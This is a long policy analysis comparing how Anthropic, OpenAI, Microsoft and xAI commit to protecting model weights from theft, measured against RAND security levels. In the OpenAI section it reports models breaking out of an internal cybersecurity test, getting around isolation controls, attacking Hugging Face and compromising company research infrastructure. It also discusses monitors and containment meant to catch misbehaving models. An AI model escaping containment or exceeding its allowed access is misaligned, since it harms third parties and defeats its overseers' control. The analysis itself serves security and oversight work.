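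This control also makes theft harder for the insiders whom ASL-3 excludes. The exclusion means only that Anthropic doesn't claim its defenses would stop them. Two employees could still get around the control by working together, or one could give a good reason for access and misuse it once a colleague approved.

Endpoint software control allows only software that Anthropic has approved in advance to run on employees' laptops and other devices. Anthropic claimed only that this control, together with its tools for detecting attacks on the devices, blocks "less sophisticated malware". Anthropic also tightened the review of code changes in sensitive repositories to make it harder for an attacker to insert a back door.

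Some of the remaining evidence concerns effort more than results. Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or related tasks, and it reported 5.2 percent. Outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design of the controls. Anthropic was also still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses, which often cause good controls to fail in practice.

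Anthropic's bandwidth limits are a network-based version of a measure in RAND's SL4, but Anthropic falls short of the goal of SL3 because it excludes insiders from the attackers it aims to stop.

### Staff at cloud partners

Anthropic offers Claude through its own services and through cloud services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose administrators might also reach the weights. ASL-3 therefore has to address those administrators, but version 2.2 does not make clear whether they count as excluded insiders.

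In a footnote, Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access to the systems that process weights. Some cloud administrators would fit that description. If they count as sophisticated insiders, ASL-3 includes no claim about a rogue engineer at a cloud company.

The opposing argument is based on the list of attackers. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which do not include cloud staff, and it listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. Google both hosts Claude and competes with Anthropic. If a hosting company's own staff can form a corporate espionage team, Anthropic promised to be highly protected against people who control the machines its model runs on. That promise is very demanding, because whoever controls a machine can usually get around the software on it.

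Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to document how its models meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment, so there is no blanket exemption for the cloud. In the activation report, Anthropic says partners must have equivalent controls, including insider threat protections, audit logs, access approval, and code review by more than one person.

But if Anthropic does not expect its own controls to stop an employee with access, equivalent controls at a partner presumably would not stop an employee with access there either. They also help less if the partner company itself decides to take the weights, since it would run the controls. The reading that excludes cloud staff seems to fit what the controls can achieve better than the opposing case does, although the opposing case seems closer to the wording of the list.

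### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0 was a comprehensive rewrite. Anthropic has revised it four times since, most recently in version 3.4 (effective July 8, 2026), and has announced no further change to the protection of weights. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
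| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced groups; probably security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
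| Misaligned AI systems that could commit serious sabotage | Report on the models, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that the systems will not do this; no RAND level |
| Automating or dramatically accelerating AI research and development | Research projects on extreme security; comprehensive records of internal AI work, analyzed by AI | A strong argument that covers groups backed by top-tier states and insiders with the most access; probably security roughly in line with SL4 |

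The new policy's most important change to the protection of weights concerns models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. The old policy required such models to be secured against theft by states. Anthropic now recommends this level of security to everyone but says it cannot commit to it unilaterally.

Anthropic still uses the ASLs to describe its current protections. It stopped using them to define future ones because it found specific lists of controls too rigid. It would rather specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should address. This approach has some merit because such a requirement, like a RAND goal, can still apply after the benchmark that once met it no longer does.

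Deciding whether an argument is strong enough is difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge all frontier developers. For now, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about Anthropic's own assessment.

For automated AI research, Anthropic wants an argument that covers even groups backed by the most capable states. The security level it recommends, SL4, falls short of this, as it does at Google DeepMind's highest threshold. However, Anthropic allows for stronger security by saying that the requirements should depend on the strongest plausible attackers.

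Anthropic makes an unusual exception to these requirements. It would not treat organizations as threats to each other's weights if they were all subject to a credible safety regime for the industry. A developer could therefore need less security as more of the world joined the regime.

The promise to maintain ASL-3 is firmer than anything in DeepMind's framework, because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. However, it covers only the strength of the measures. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic says it will maintain the rigor of its protections but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". This is honest, since nobody can guarantee how good attackers will become, but it means Anthropic could keep its promise while becoming able to stop a smaller share of them.

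The RSP is also not meant to cover every legal duty. Anthropic addresses laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. It warns that the RSP's use of "catastrophic risk" does not follow any particular statute's definition. Readers therefore can't treat the RSP's thresholds as the legal triggers for protecting weights.

### The argument for not acting alone

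Anthropic says it separates its own plan from its recommendations because of a collective-action problem. The total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

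This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional promise to pause, but a weaker one against a promise to protect weights from states. Better security costs money and slows researchers down, but a company can often improve it without stopping development. Anthropic would need to show that SL4 is so burdensome that the company would fall behind, and the general argument does not establish this.

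If Anthropic stays at the frontier to influence how the industry develops, it also loses some of that influence when a less careful group steals its best model. The thief gets the capability without the years of work and probably without the safeguards. Wanting to stay ahead is therefore a reason for Anthropic to spend more on security, even if nobody else does.

Google DeepMind's argument about less careful rivals is a better reason not to act alone on security, but its strength depends on how close those rivals are.

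Anthropic partly allows for this with commitments that depend on its competitors. In these commitments, "highly capable" means that a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it will require a strong argument along the lines of its industry recommendations. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make the argument or no longer has a significant lead.
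- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Something close to SL4 could therefore become binding if Anthropic were far ahead or if all its competitors were demonstrably careful. The commitments are much weaker when several companies are close together and at least one has poor or unknown security, which is probably when the collective-action problem is worst. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so.

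### Security goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's concrete plans for better security are in the Roadmap, which it describes in the RSP as containing "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The October 19, 2026 version has two goals that directly concern the theft of weights.

Under the broader one, "Leveling up across the board", Anthropic aims to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. It reasons that an attacker will look for the weakest link, so many small things have to be right. In October it added the physical security of data centers and the security of its computing platform. Both matter more as Anthropic builds its own data centers and runs its software directly on machines, without a cloud provider's software in between. This should make it less dependent on other companies' administrators, but it will also have to handle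 more of the security itself.

By January 1, 2027, Anthropic also wants to move toward an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behavior by insiders, including the AI systems themselves. Of Anthropic's goals, this one most directly addresses the people whom ASL-3 excludes. It would mainly help detect a theft, though, so someone would still need to be able to stop the copy from leaving the company.

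Anthropic called its most ambitious security work "moonshot" research projects. *Previous goals*, its archive of old Roadmap entries, shows that the company listed several candidates in February 2026 and chose two others in April. The February candidates included stricter vetting of staff in high-risk jobs and a system in which even Anthropic's own researchers would use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights.

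One was a small-scale prototype of how its research would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strong physical protection. Anthropic planned to finish the first phase by May 15. That phase consisted of an inventory of the necessary parts and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. On May 5 it moved the date to September 30 to put more people on the leveling-up goal. It also said early discussions had made it skeptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed".

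In October Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had built prototype environments to measure how much productivity it would lose, made the inventory and begun to put some of the controls into production. It had not focused on physical protection. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is an advance on its position in May, although isolating a finished model that answers requests is easier than isolating researchers who constantly change their models and tools.

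The other project checks that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Anthropic built a working prototype and, in the process, began to sign all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments that models read and produce. This would help it notice if an attacker secretly changed or replaced a model. But the check does little to prevent exfiltration, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged.

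Anthropic then marked the moonshot goal complete and removed it from the Roadmap. The remaining goals may still help against powerful states, but none has the stated purpose of finding "unprecedented levels of security" against the world's best-resourced attackers.

Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It recommends that the industry have something like SL4 at that threshold, but its own target date for leveling up security is several months later. Anthropic is not predicting that its systems will reach the threshold that early, and it may finish many of the security improvements ahead of schedule. However, the Roadmap gives no date by which Anthropic expects to reach SL4.

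### What the Risk Reports disclose

Since version 3.0, Anthropic has promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report has to describe the company's security measures and explain whether Anthropic considers the remaining risk justified. The February 2026 report was the first.

Its appendix on model weights lists ten controls. Some were already described in 2025, such as the bandwidth limits, which Anthropic says make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable". Others add details, such as requiring employees with privileged cloud access to log in again every hour and using technical controls to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter. The system also rejects requests for sensitive resources from unapproved networks, even if a thief uses a valid login.

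This is a respectable list, and several of the defenses on it would hinder an ordinary criminal who has stolen a password. But the appendix contains no results from simulated attacks, so readers learn which defenses exist and very little about how well they work. Anthropic left out some details for public safety, which is understandable because a thief could use them.

The February report is also inconsistent about state attackers. In one passage, Anthropic excludes only state programs that specifically target it, as version 2.2 does. In another, it says that theft would be difficult for most attackers "excluding sophisticated insiders and attackers with nation-state backing". A state-backed group that sends the same malicious email to thousands of companies is in scope under the first passage but seems to be excluded by the second. Anthropic may have worded this loosely, but the ASL-3 promise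 depends on which attackers are in scope.

Anthropic considers two ways stolen weights might help someone make a biological weapon. An attacker could steal the weights for private use, which Anthropic thinks would be very challenging for most attackers. Or a thief could make a version without safeguards widely available. Anthropic considers this unlikely because the thief would also have to release the model without Anthropic noticing and acting to shut it down.

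This second step is probably less of an obstacle than Anthropic suggests. Shutting down the original source does not remove copies that people have already downloaded. A thief could also sell the model quietly to a few buyers. Anthropic's low estimate of this risk therefore has to rest mostly on how hard the weights are to steal.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's cybersecurity content, says that offensive cyber capabilities prompted more of the report's changes than anything else, including in its appendix on weight security. However, offensive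 cyber is not one of the four threats for which the RSP sets thresholds, so no level of hacking ability automatically leads to stronger protection of a model's weights.

The August report also disclosed a failure in the safeguards around Anthropic's product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls it the most serious thing in the document. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the contractor chats. Contractors could have received answers that the classifiers would normally block, but this was not a weight-security failure because it did not give them a copy of the model.

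The incident has some indirect relevance to weights. Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months that an important control was off in one part of its operations, and a similar mistake with a bandwidth limit or an approval rule could be just as hard to see from outside. Nothing in these accounts indicates that this happened. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming information it didn't have to disclose, and a company that published less might look safer without being so.

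Anthropic also disclosed an internal system that it calls Model 2. Axios describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos, Anthropic's top model line, and says Anthropic has no plans to release it. Customers can't misuse an unreleased model, so the security of its weights matters even more than product filters.

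## OpenAI: lists of controls and security certificates

OpenAI grades its models' capabilities but doesn't publish a grade for how well it protects their weights. Its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI requires a list of security controls for High models. It promised stricter security for Critical models but had not worked out the details when it wrote the framework. In September 2026, it announced that a model called Astra had reached Critical.

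### From the beta to version 2

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI promised to tailor its security to the risk that a model posed. A riskier model should therefore get more protection, but the promise did not specify how much. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that risk levels also limited which models OpenAI would deploy or develop.

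Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 15, 2025. It drops the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part in its work. The remaining levels, High and Critical, apply to three kinds of capability that could cause severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Capability | High | Critical |
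|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to larger attack campaigns, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal |
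| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research and development |

The security requirement is the same for all three capabilities. At High, OpenAI requires controls that meet its "High standard". At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

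OpenAI applies a single High security standard both to models that speed up AI research and to models that help with weapons, whereas Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for the former. Security is the only safeguard OpenAI requires for a model at the High self-improvement threshold. OpenAI says it needs to make significant progress on security by that point because the investments needed for the Critical threshold will take time.

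The High security controls apply while OpenAI is still developing a model. Filters and other safeguards against misuse don't have to be in place until just before OpenAI releases the model to customers.

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is firmer than anything in DeepMind's current framework, although the word "specified" weakens it. Taken literally, that word would let OpenAI resume work as soon as it had written a standard down. But version 2 also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the better reading is that the controls must be in place too.

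OpenAI also sets stricter conditions than DeepMind for lowering its security requirements in response to a rival's weak security. It may do so if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. DeepMind only has to match its rivals and doesn't promise to disclose the change.

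### What the High standard requires

OpenAI sets out the High security standard in an appendix, under six headings:

- threat modeling, which means working out how adversaries might reach the models and reviewing the answer regularly
- defense in depth, with overlapping barriers such as data center security, separate network segments and encryption
- access management, including multifactor authentication, logs and access only for people whose jobs require it
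- secure development and supply chains, including code analysis, vetting of suppliers and approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure
- operational security, including staff on call around the clock, prompt patching and simulated attacks
- auditing and transparency, with regular outside audits and public summaries of the findings

A company that implemented all of these controls well would be hard to steal from, but the list gives few of the quantities that distinguish one RAND level from the next. For example, RAND specifies the number of independent security layers for SL3 and above, while OpenAI asks for "multiple defensive barriers". OpenAI also writes that access to a model "may require additional approvals", so one person's approval might be enough.

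It is also a little unclear how binding the list is. OpenAI says it "will require" these practices for High models, but it introduces the whole appendix as illustrative examples. The "will require" statement is more specific, so it probably takes precedence. That would commit OpenAI to the practices, but not to implementing them at any particular strength.

OpenAI says its practices aim to protect against "external and internal adversaries". That phrase covers amateurs, criminal syndicates, resentful researchers and the most capable intelligence services, a range that spans all five of RAND's attacker classes. OpenAI doesn't say which of these attackers a High model's defenses should be likely to stop, so the High standard has neither a graded scale nor a usable threat-actor goal.

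For misuse, the same appendix starts with a claim, for example that malicious users cannot get the dangerous capability out of the model. It then lists safeguards that could support the claim and ways to test them, such as measuring the resources a hired attacker needs to succeed. OpenAI does the same for models that act against their developer's intentions, but not for security, which is an odd omission. An equivalent security claim might be that ten professional hackers with a million dollars could not copy the weights, and OpenAI could test it by hiring such a team.

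OpenAI may well identify internally the attackers it has in mind. It says it handles security controls much as it handles other safeguards, and it prepares a Safeguards Report that lists the controls against each route to severe harm, with details of their efficacy. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, uses the report to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. OpenAI promises to publish information about its safeguards for High models, but it may redact or summarize this for safety or to protect intellectual property, so the attackers could appear only in the internal report.

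OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced version 2 and advertised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risks. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "clearly better but underspecified". It objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection to safeguards in general applies especially to security, because two companies could carry out every practice on OpenAI's list, and one might stop an OC4 operation while the other lost its weights to an OC3 group.

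### The security chapter of the Frontier Governance Framework

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The new framework's security chapter is much shorter than the 2025 appendix but describes some controls on weights more precisely.

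| Heading | Controls that OpenAI lists |
|---|---|
| Protection of unreleased model weights | Encryption in storage and in transit; continuous monitoring; multifactor authentication; approval by several people; detailed logs; physical access controls and inspections |
| Interface access to unreleased model parameters | Authorized staff only; regular reviews of access; rate limits; monitoring |
| Insider threats | Screening and training of employees and contractors; monitoring for unusual activity; models run in sandboxes, with outgoing traffic restricted by default |
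| Security assurance | Simulated attacks, penetration tests and vulnerability scans; SOC 2 Type II audits; ISO 27001 certification; programs for outsiders to report flaws; incident response at all hours |

The headings closely follow those of the EU Code of Practice. "Unreleased" presumably refers to any weights that OpenAI hasn't published for download, including those of models already available in ChatGPT. If it meant only models not yet launched, the first two rows would not cover the weights of OpenAI's current products.

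Requiring approval by several people improves on "may require additional approvals" and resembles Anthropic's two-party authorization. OpenAI gives no figures for its rate limits or its restrictions on outgoing traffic, so readers can't tell how much these controls would slow a thief.

The two certificates concern the company's security as a whole. ISO 27001 certification attests that an organization has a working system for managing information security, and a SOC 2 Type II report attests that an auditor found the organization's chosen controls operating over a period of time. Both are evidence that OpenAI carries out at least some of what it describes, but they don't indicate which attackers would fail to steal the model weights.

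The controls also correspond to several different RAND levels, so a reader can't infer a single level from them. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, so it may have stronger controls that it doesn't mention.

OpenAI grades capabilities more finely in this framework than in the Preparedness Framework, with three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control. For cyberattacks and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds, and Tier 1 covers models below them. OpenAI says it tailors its safety mitigations to a model's capability. In the security chapter, it promises a "risk-based approach" to allocating resources but ties no control to any tier, so under this text a Tier 1 model and a Tier 3 model could have the same protection.

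OpenAI also doesn't name any outside attacker here. It names insiders and describes measures against them, but it doesn't claim that these would stop an employee who has legitimate access to the weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is more informative on this point because it explicitly excludes such employees from the threats it covers. OpenAI describes the document as the public summary of a fuller Safety and Security Framework for the EU, which may identify the outside attackers.

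### Astra and the missing Critical standard

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required.

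OpenAI introduced stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, more monitoring and "enhanced model weight protections and encryption". Only the last item is specifically about weights, and OpenAI didn't explain what it had enhanced. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

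Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. OpenAI now required stronger isolation wherever its systems run code written by a model. It had cut off more of its riskier workloads from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that people or programs hold even when they don't need them. It was also investing in automated tests that would use its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

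One of the new requirements comes close to a security goal. OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising a single workload or supporting service would not be enough to gain unauthorized access to the internet or other internal networks. A tester could check this by taking over one workload and trying to reach either. The requirement resembles RAND's demand for independent layers, although OpenAI doesn't say how skilled an attacker the controls should withstand.

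OpenAI also wrote that it required "the strictest level of security safeguards" for work involving Astra or cyber models. So it has levels of security, at least informally, but it hasn't published their names, the safeguards in each or which attackers they are meant to stop.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* describes this as the first time an OpenAI model had triggered the company's tougher safeguards. Its main examples are training Astra to be less likely to help with harmful cyber requests and monitoring it for signs that it has broken through its safeguards. Neither is likely to restrain someone who has stolen the weights and could use Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws. Protection against theft therefore matters more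 for Astra than for earlier models.

OpenAI may not have kept its promise to halt development, because it did not stop all work on Astra. On August 18, it said that some training and evaluation met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, so the promise may not have applied, and the new requirements may have amounted to the missing standard. However, OpenAI says in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that practice, the promise would have applied from August 7.

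Version 2 doesn't contain a Critical standard, so an outsider can't settle the matter by comparing the new requirements with one. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached Critical before OpenAI had updated the framework, and *Path to Astra* still links to the April 2025 version.

### Containing a model and stopping a thief

OpenAI made many of the August changes in response to a separate incident that did not involve Astra. Earlier that summer, OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around controls meant to isolate them and also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure.

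This was a failure of containment, which is different from theft of the weights. Containment keeps a model's actions within set boundaries. When a model writes and runs code, the code usually runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, while the weights sit on other machines, so code that escapes the sandbox has not necessarily come near the weights. A thief may also be able to steal the weights without touching the sandbox, for example by bribing an administrator.

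Some of OpenAI's controls help with both problems and others with only one.

| Control | Against a model that breaks out | Against a person stealing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes for running code | Main barrier | Useful if the thief got in through that code |
| Restricted outgoing traffic | Limits what the model can reach | Slows or blocks copying, if it covers the machines that hold the weights |
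| Fewer standing privileges | Leaves fewer permissions to exploit | Leaves fewer permissions to exploit |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Can catch an escape in progress | Little use unless the thief works through the model |
| Encryption of the weights | Useful only if the model tries to copy them | Useful unless the thief also gets the keys |
| Staff screening | None | Useful against insiders |

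OpenAI's expanded monitoring is designed to catch misbehaving models. It would probably not stop a contractor from copying a weight file from storage, which limits how much it should count as weight security. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors. If a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

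The escapes are still somewhat relevant to theft because they showed that the internal barriers in OpenAI's research network were weaker than the company had assumed. A human hacker who took over the same workload might have been able to follow the same route. The escapes don't show how hard it would have been for a hacker to get in, or how well OpenAI protected the weights themselves.

They also show the limits of a list of controls. The *Frontier Governance Framework* listed sandboxes and restricted outgoing traffic among OpenAI's measures only a few months before OpenAI announced the August changes. The description may have been accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the sandboxes would hold against a capable attacker, and OpenAI's isolation controls failed to hold in the cybersecurity test.

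### Controls that can change without a new scale

An advantage of OpenAI's approach is that the company can update its controls without revising a scale. For High models, OpenAI requires regular reviews of its threat models and updates to its controls as technology and threats evolve. In August 2026 it introduced stricter isolation within weeks, without first rewriting its framework. A company that had to amend a published scale might have reacted more slowly or put off the change.

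The same freedom also lets OpenAI weaken its controls. It could relax a rate limit or let more people approve access, and its published description would still be accurate but would give readers no baseline for noticing the change.

OpenAI could name the attackers its controls are meant to stop and still keep nearly all of this flexibility, much as DeepMind adopts RAND's goals without the benchmarks. For example, it could write that its High standard should probably stop criminal groups and employees with access, but not a determined state, and remain free to change any control on its list. It might worry about revealing the limits of its defenses, but an intelligence service that wanted the weights would probably test those defenses anyway.

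### The promised rewrite

The August changes were supposed to lead to a new framework. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results). OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify these practices.

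OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no rewritten Preparedness Framework among its posts from October 7 to November 9. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18) describes the company's protections from training to release under the headings of sandboxing, alignment, monitoring and misuse. These protections again mainly concern what a model does or what customers do with it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and how the company monitors them. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may get access to source code and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights from different stages of training. The arrangement could improve containment, but it also increases the number of people who could take or leak the checkpoints, unless the assessors use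 them only through a restricted interface.

OpenAI has proposed an industry-wide scale of capability thresholds, People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported on December 1. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the first threshold to prioritize monitorability, meaning how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. It would relax the limits as confidence in safety, security and alignment techniques grew. The proposal as reported has no corresponding scale for security and doesn't specify which thieves a developer should be able to stop at any threshold.

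## Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Amazon: named attackers and limits on access

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that specializes in evaluating AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve developers and finds a weight-security element in eleven. The exception is Naver, a South Korean internet company, although it does have safeguards for released models and conditions for halting a release. The comparison counts whether a framework includes such an element, regardless of its strength, so DeepMind's use of RAND security levels counts the same as a sentence that lists three controls.

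Microsoft, Meta and xAI have revised their frameworks since METR's December 2025 edition, and all three frameworks still cover model weights. Like OpenAI, they do not commit to a numbered security level. But Microsoft and xAI name attackers more specifically than OpenAI does, and Meta focuses on access to the weights.

### Microsoft: most cybercriminals, and insiders

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is separate from OpenAI's newer framework of the same title. Microsoft published the first version in February 2025 and the current one a year later. It rates its models as low, medium, high or critical risk for CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It also tracks loss of control and harmful manipulation but has not set thresholds for them, so neither has a rating that could require stronger security.

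Microsoft protects a model's weights more strongly the higher the model's rating. It first screens its most advanced models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, that tend to come before dangerous ones. Every model it screens gets "robust baseline security protection". The screening starts during training, so some protection should be in place before anyone knows how capable the model will be.

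For a model rated high, Microsoft promises security measures "protective against most cybercrime groups and insider threats". A model can get this rating by giving someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known CBRN weapon, by doing several days' worth of general work on its own, or by handling the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert.

This is a real threat-actor goal, and it sounds much like RAND's SL3, which also covers criminals and insiders, but it may be weaker. Most cybercrime groups are probably less capable than the major ones in RAND's OC3 class, so a company could stop most of them and still lose its weights to a group that SL3 should probably stop. It is also unclear whether "most" applies to the insiders. Unlike Anthropic, Microsoft at least doesn't exclude employees who have access to the weights.

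Microsoft gives three examples of what it requires at this rating. It limits access to the weights of its most capable models to core research and to safety and security teams. It encrypts the weights and protects them with several layers of controls, in case some fail. It also runs simulated attacks that imitate "relevant threat actors seeking to steal the model weights", with outside testers where appropriate. These attacks can test whether the controls meet the goal, since testers can imitate a cybercrime group and see whether they reach the weights, but Microsoft doesn't promise to publish the results.

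Microsoft is vaguer about critical models, which include any model that can fully automate AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labor. These models get the "highest level of security safeguards", but Microsoft says the safeguards still need work and investment. The requirements "will likely include" hardened workstations that resist tampering and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world. The bandwidth limits resemble a measure in RAND's SL4 benchmark. Critical security should presumably stop at least the criminals and insiders named at the high rating, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it should stop a state. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a similar capability.

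Microsoft also says it uses RAND's security levels to guide its requirements for unreleased weights. It does not name a level, so readers can learn little from this about how much protection the weights receive.

Microsoft bases a model's security on the rating it gives the model before adding safeguards such as refusals. That is the right rating to use, because a thief can train the refusals away. But when setting the rating, Microsoft can also consider how much the model adds to tools that are already available, including open-weight models. If another company published the weights of an equally capable model, Microsoft could rate its own model lower and protect it less. This is easier to defend than DeepMind's option of matching what rivals do, because anyone can get a published model but would still have to steal a rival's poorly guarded one.

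Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. In principle this could apply to a critical model whose weights it can't yet secure. But the check that comes before this promise re-evaluates the model to confirm that its capabilities rate low or medium with the safeguards in place. Filters and refusals can change the result of this evaluation, but the security of the weights can't, so Microsoft would need another way to notice inadequate security.

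The framework also seems to leave out many of the weights that Microsoft holds. It covers Microsoft's own frontier models, and another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. It does not list models that Microsoft only hosts, although Microsoft's cloud hosts models from other developers, including Claude. Customers who want to know how well Microsoft protects Claude's weights therefore have to look to Anthropic, which says that its partners must have equivalent controls.

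### xAI: from a bold claim to a broader list

xAI (2025), the developer of Grok, made the most confident claim about weights in any of these frameworks. In a text dated December 30, 2025, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53, it said its security was "sufficient" to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The other developers mostly describe what they aim to do, or what they will do once a model becomes dangerous. xAI said that it had already done it.

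xAI's claim is hard to place on RAND's scale. Taken literally, it covers everyone who doesn't work for a state, from amateurs to well-funded syndicates, including employees with a login. On this reading, xAI claimed to meet the goal of SL3, and more firmly than RAND, which says only that SL3 should probably stop such attackers. xAI may instead have meant a determined individual hacker, which would be closer to SL2. The word "motivated" doesn't settle which reading is right, because RAND's classes depend on people, time and money, and an attacker can be highly motivated without having any of these.

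As support, xAI listed three practices: encrypting the weights, restricting access by role, and monitoring in real time to prevent unauthorized transfers. These are sensible, but many companies do all three and still get hacked. xAI may have had an insider threat program and independent layers of security, both of which are in RAND's SL3 benchmark, but it didn't mention them. It also reported no audit or simulated attack. It gave no numerical measure for theft, though it committed to numbers elsewhere in the same text. For example, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry.

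The claim is gone from the current version, effective June 30, 2026. xAI (2026) now promises to maintain a "documented Security Goal", a term from the EU Code of Practice, and to review it at least once a year. In it, xAI will identify the attackers it has in mind, including insiders, groups that work for a state, sophisticated non-state attackers, and any "other foreseeable actors".

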